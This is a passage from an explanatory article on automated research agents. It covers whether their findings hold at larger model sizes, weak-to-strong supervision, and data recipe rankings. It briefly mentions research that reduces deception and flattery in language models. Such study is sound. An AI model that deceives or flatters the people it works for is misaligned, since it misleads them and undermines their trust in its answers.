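All three settings are forms of regularization, so the reversals may have a single cause. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, which leaves 500 images per class instead of 5,000. A model nearly four times the size, trained on fewer images per class, is more likely to memorize them and so benefits more from regularization. Training the 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-10 would show how much of the change came from size alone.

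The evidence is also weaker for label smoothing than for the others. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, so 0.13 points is a difference of 13 images. The agent never tested how much its results varied between seeds, although its instructions suggested doing so.

Even so, the pattern is plausible for language models too, since Muon's weight decay also hurt in the speedrun and helped in longer runs.

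The researchers then moved the image experiments to ImageNet, a much larger dataset, but kept the model at about 22 million parameters. Only 2 of the agent's 18 changes helped, compared with about a third in the earlier phases. The best design raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 percent after 100 passes through the data. The researchers ended the project without training that design for the planned 300 passes, so they did not test whether this small gain would hold in a longer run.

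### Ranking data recipes again at 7 billion parameters

A small model may be more useful for ruling out bad ideas than for choosing among good ones. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for the best way to choose finetuning examples from a pool of 90,000. A recipe is a sequence of steps that filter, combine or deduplicate the examples. Language models helped propose and rank recipes. The researchers tested up to 15 recipes per search, each by finetuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaging its scores on four tests.

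They then used seven of the resulting datasets to finetune a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

| Recipe | Score at 1.5 billion | Rank | Score at 7 billion | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 2 | 51.92 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 1 | 51.90 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 4 | 51.76 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 5 | 50.33 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 3 | 49.22 | 5 | 4 |
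| 6 | 25.74 | 7 | 44.54 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 25.90 | 6 | 39.47 | 7 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* items whose squared rank differences add up to *S*, it is

1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

With *S* = 10 and *n* = 7, the correlation is 1 − 60/336, or 0.82. Much of the agreement comes from recipes 6 and 7, which were far behind the others at both sizes. Without them, *S* is 8 and the correlation falls to 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. Five recipes ranked at random would match at least that well about 17 percent of the time.

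The small model was still useful for choosing a recipe. Recipe 2, which scored highest on the small model, came within 0.02 points of the best recipe at 7 billion parameters. But recipe 3 was 6 points behind the leader at the smaller size and only 0.16 behind at the larger one. Keeping only the small model's top three recipes would have meant discarding one of the three best for the larger model.

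These rankings don't show how large the benefit is at 7 billion parameters, because they leave out a model finetuned on the whole pool. At 1.5 billion parameters, the search's typical best recipe beat that baseline by 3.4 points. Wu and colleagues treat the small model's ranking as an approximate guide and recommend testing at the larger size before drawing final conclusions.

### A test on a production Claude model

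Anthropic tried an agent's discovery on a production model in a project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, which resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

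The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. A method scored 0 if the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student did as well as one trained on correct labels. Two researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

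Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on two new kinds of task, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. The methods' success therefore depended on the task even with the same model.

For the production test, the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The announcement calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical account says it scored 0.78 in the small experiment. So the researchers apparently never tested the method that scored 0.97 in production.

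The method corrects the weak teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own preferences:

1. It asks the untrained strong model to choose between two replies, using several prompts and both orders, and measures how strongly the model prefers one.
2. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on examples of each kind.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's preference.
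4. It trains the student on the revised labels, then uses the student's predictions to revise them again.

Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70 percent of the time, while the strong model gives A only a 10 percent chance of being better. The revised probability for A is

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.21

so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model has no clear preference and gives A a 50 percent chance, the revised probability is 0.7 and the teacher's label stands.

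According to Wen and colleagues at Anthropic, the second case is close to what happened in production. The model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they asked only for a one-letter answer and never let the model reason first. If so, the idea might still work with a better way of asking. The idea did fail to transfer in this test, but the data, training system and model all differed from those in the small experiment, so the larger size may not have caused the failure.

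A follow-up had better results with smaller increases in model size. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one GPU. When the researchers applied a leading method for each behaviour to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, all ten methods still helped. The result is more convincing because in four cases the larger model came from a different developer, so the method could not have depended on one family of models.

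However, the baseline was the larger model without any of this training, so the test shows that the methods still helped, but not that they beat a well-tuned existing recipe.

Chen and colleagues also tried leaving out the small models. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The agent experimented on the model it was meant to improve, so its findings didn't have to transfer from a smaller one. Experimenting directly on the large model was practical for finetuning, where the best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, but it wouldn't be for pretraining.

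### Comparing the designs and adding tests of scale

| Test | Change in model size | Who got new tuning at the larger scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, round one | 4.8 times | Neither side in the agent's search | 1.12 times faster |
| *Auto-Research Arena*, unchanged programs | None, but six times longer | Neither side | All six worse at the end |
| *Auto-Research Arena*, new search | None, but six times longer | Only the new design | Loss 2 percent lower |
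| Image classifier | 3.8 times, with new data | The agent retested settings one at a time | Three settings reversed |
| Data recipes | 4.7 times | Not reported | Rank correlation of 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not public | The new method, in a few configurations | No significant gain |
| Ten alignment methods | 1.8 to 4.7 times | Not reported | All ten beat the untrained model |

Every known increase in model size in the table is less than fivefold. By comparison, Kimi K2 has more than 8,000 times as many parameters as the speedrun's model, or about 260 times as many counting only those it uses for each token. An earlier agent system, ASI-Arch (2025), tested its discoveries across a somewhat larger increase. It screened new designs for linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation on long texts, in models of about 20 million parameters and retrained promising ones at 340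 million, which is still small by current standards.

The differences in the tuning column affect how to read the results. Autoresearch's speedup may understate what the changes can do, because Karpathy had the agent tune them at 12 layers, while contestants had already tuned the baseline at about the larger size. The new search in *Auto-Research Arena* has the opposite bias, in favor of the agent's changes. Giving both sides an equal search at the larger scale would make the comparison fairer, but it would lose much of the saving from small runs.

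Reports of failures also vary. Ning and colleagues logged 592 valid trials that brought no improvement, along with crashes and rule violations, and Anthropic published its failed production test. These records help researchers estimate how often an idea works, but they mostly cover failures in small models. To estimate transfer, researchers still need to know how many of the changes an agent rejected would have worked in a larger model.

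Nanochat's rule about model depths and the training method in *AutoLLMResearch* are two attempts to make scale part of the search. The study of image classifiers proposes labelling each finding with the model size and dataset where it held, and having the agent recheck its most important findings whenever the model size or dataset changes.

With a fixed amount of compute, longer tests mean testing fewer ideas. In one of *Auto-Research Arena*'s experiments, 20 GPU-hours was enough for 60 candidates at 20 minutes each or 12 at 100 minutes. A search can still cover many ideas by testing them all on a small model and retesting only the survivors on a larger one. Using autoresearch's figures, 700 five-minute runs take about 58 hours. Retesting the 20 survivors separately in two-hour runs would take another 40 hours, or several times that if each needed repeated runs to measure a gain of less than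 1 percent. Retesting all 700 would take about two months. Retesting 20 of the rejected changes, chosen at random, would take only another 40 hours and give a first estimate of how many useful ideas the small runs had rejected.
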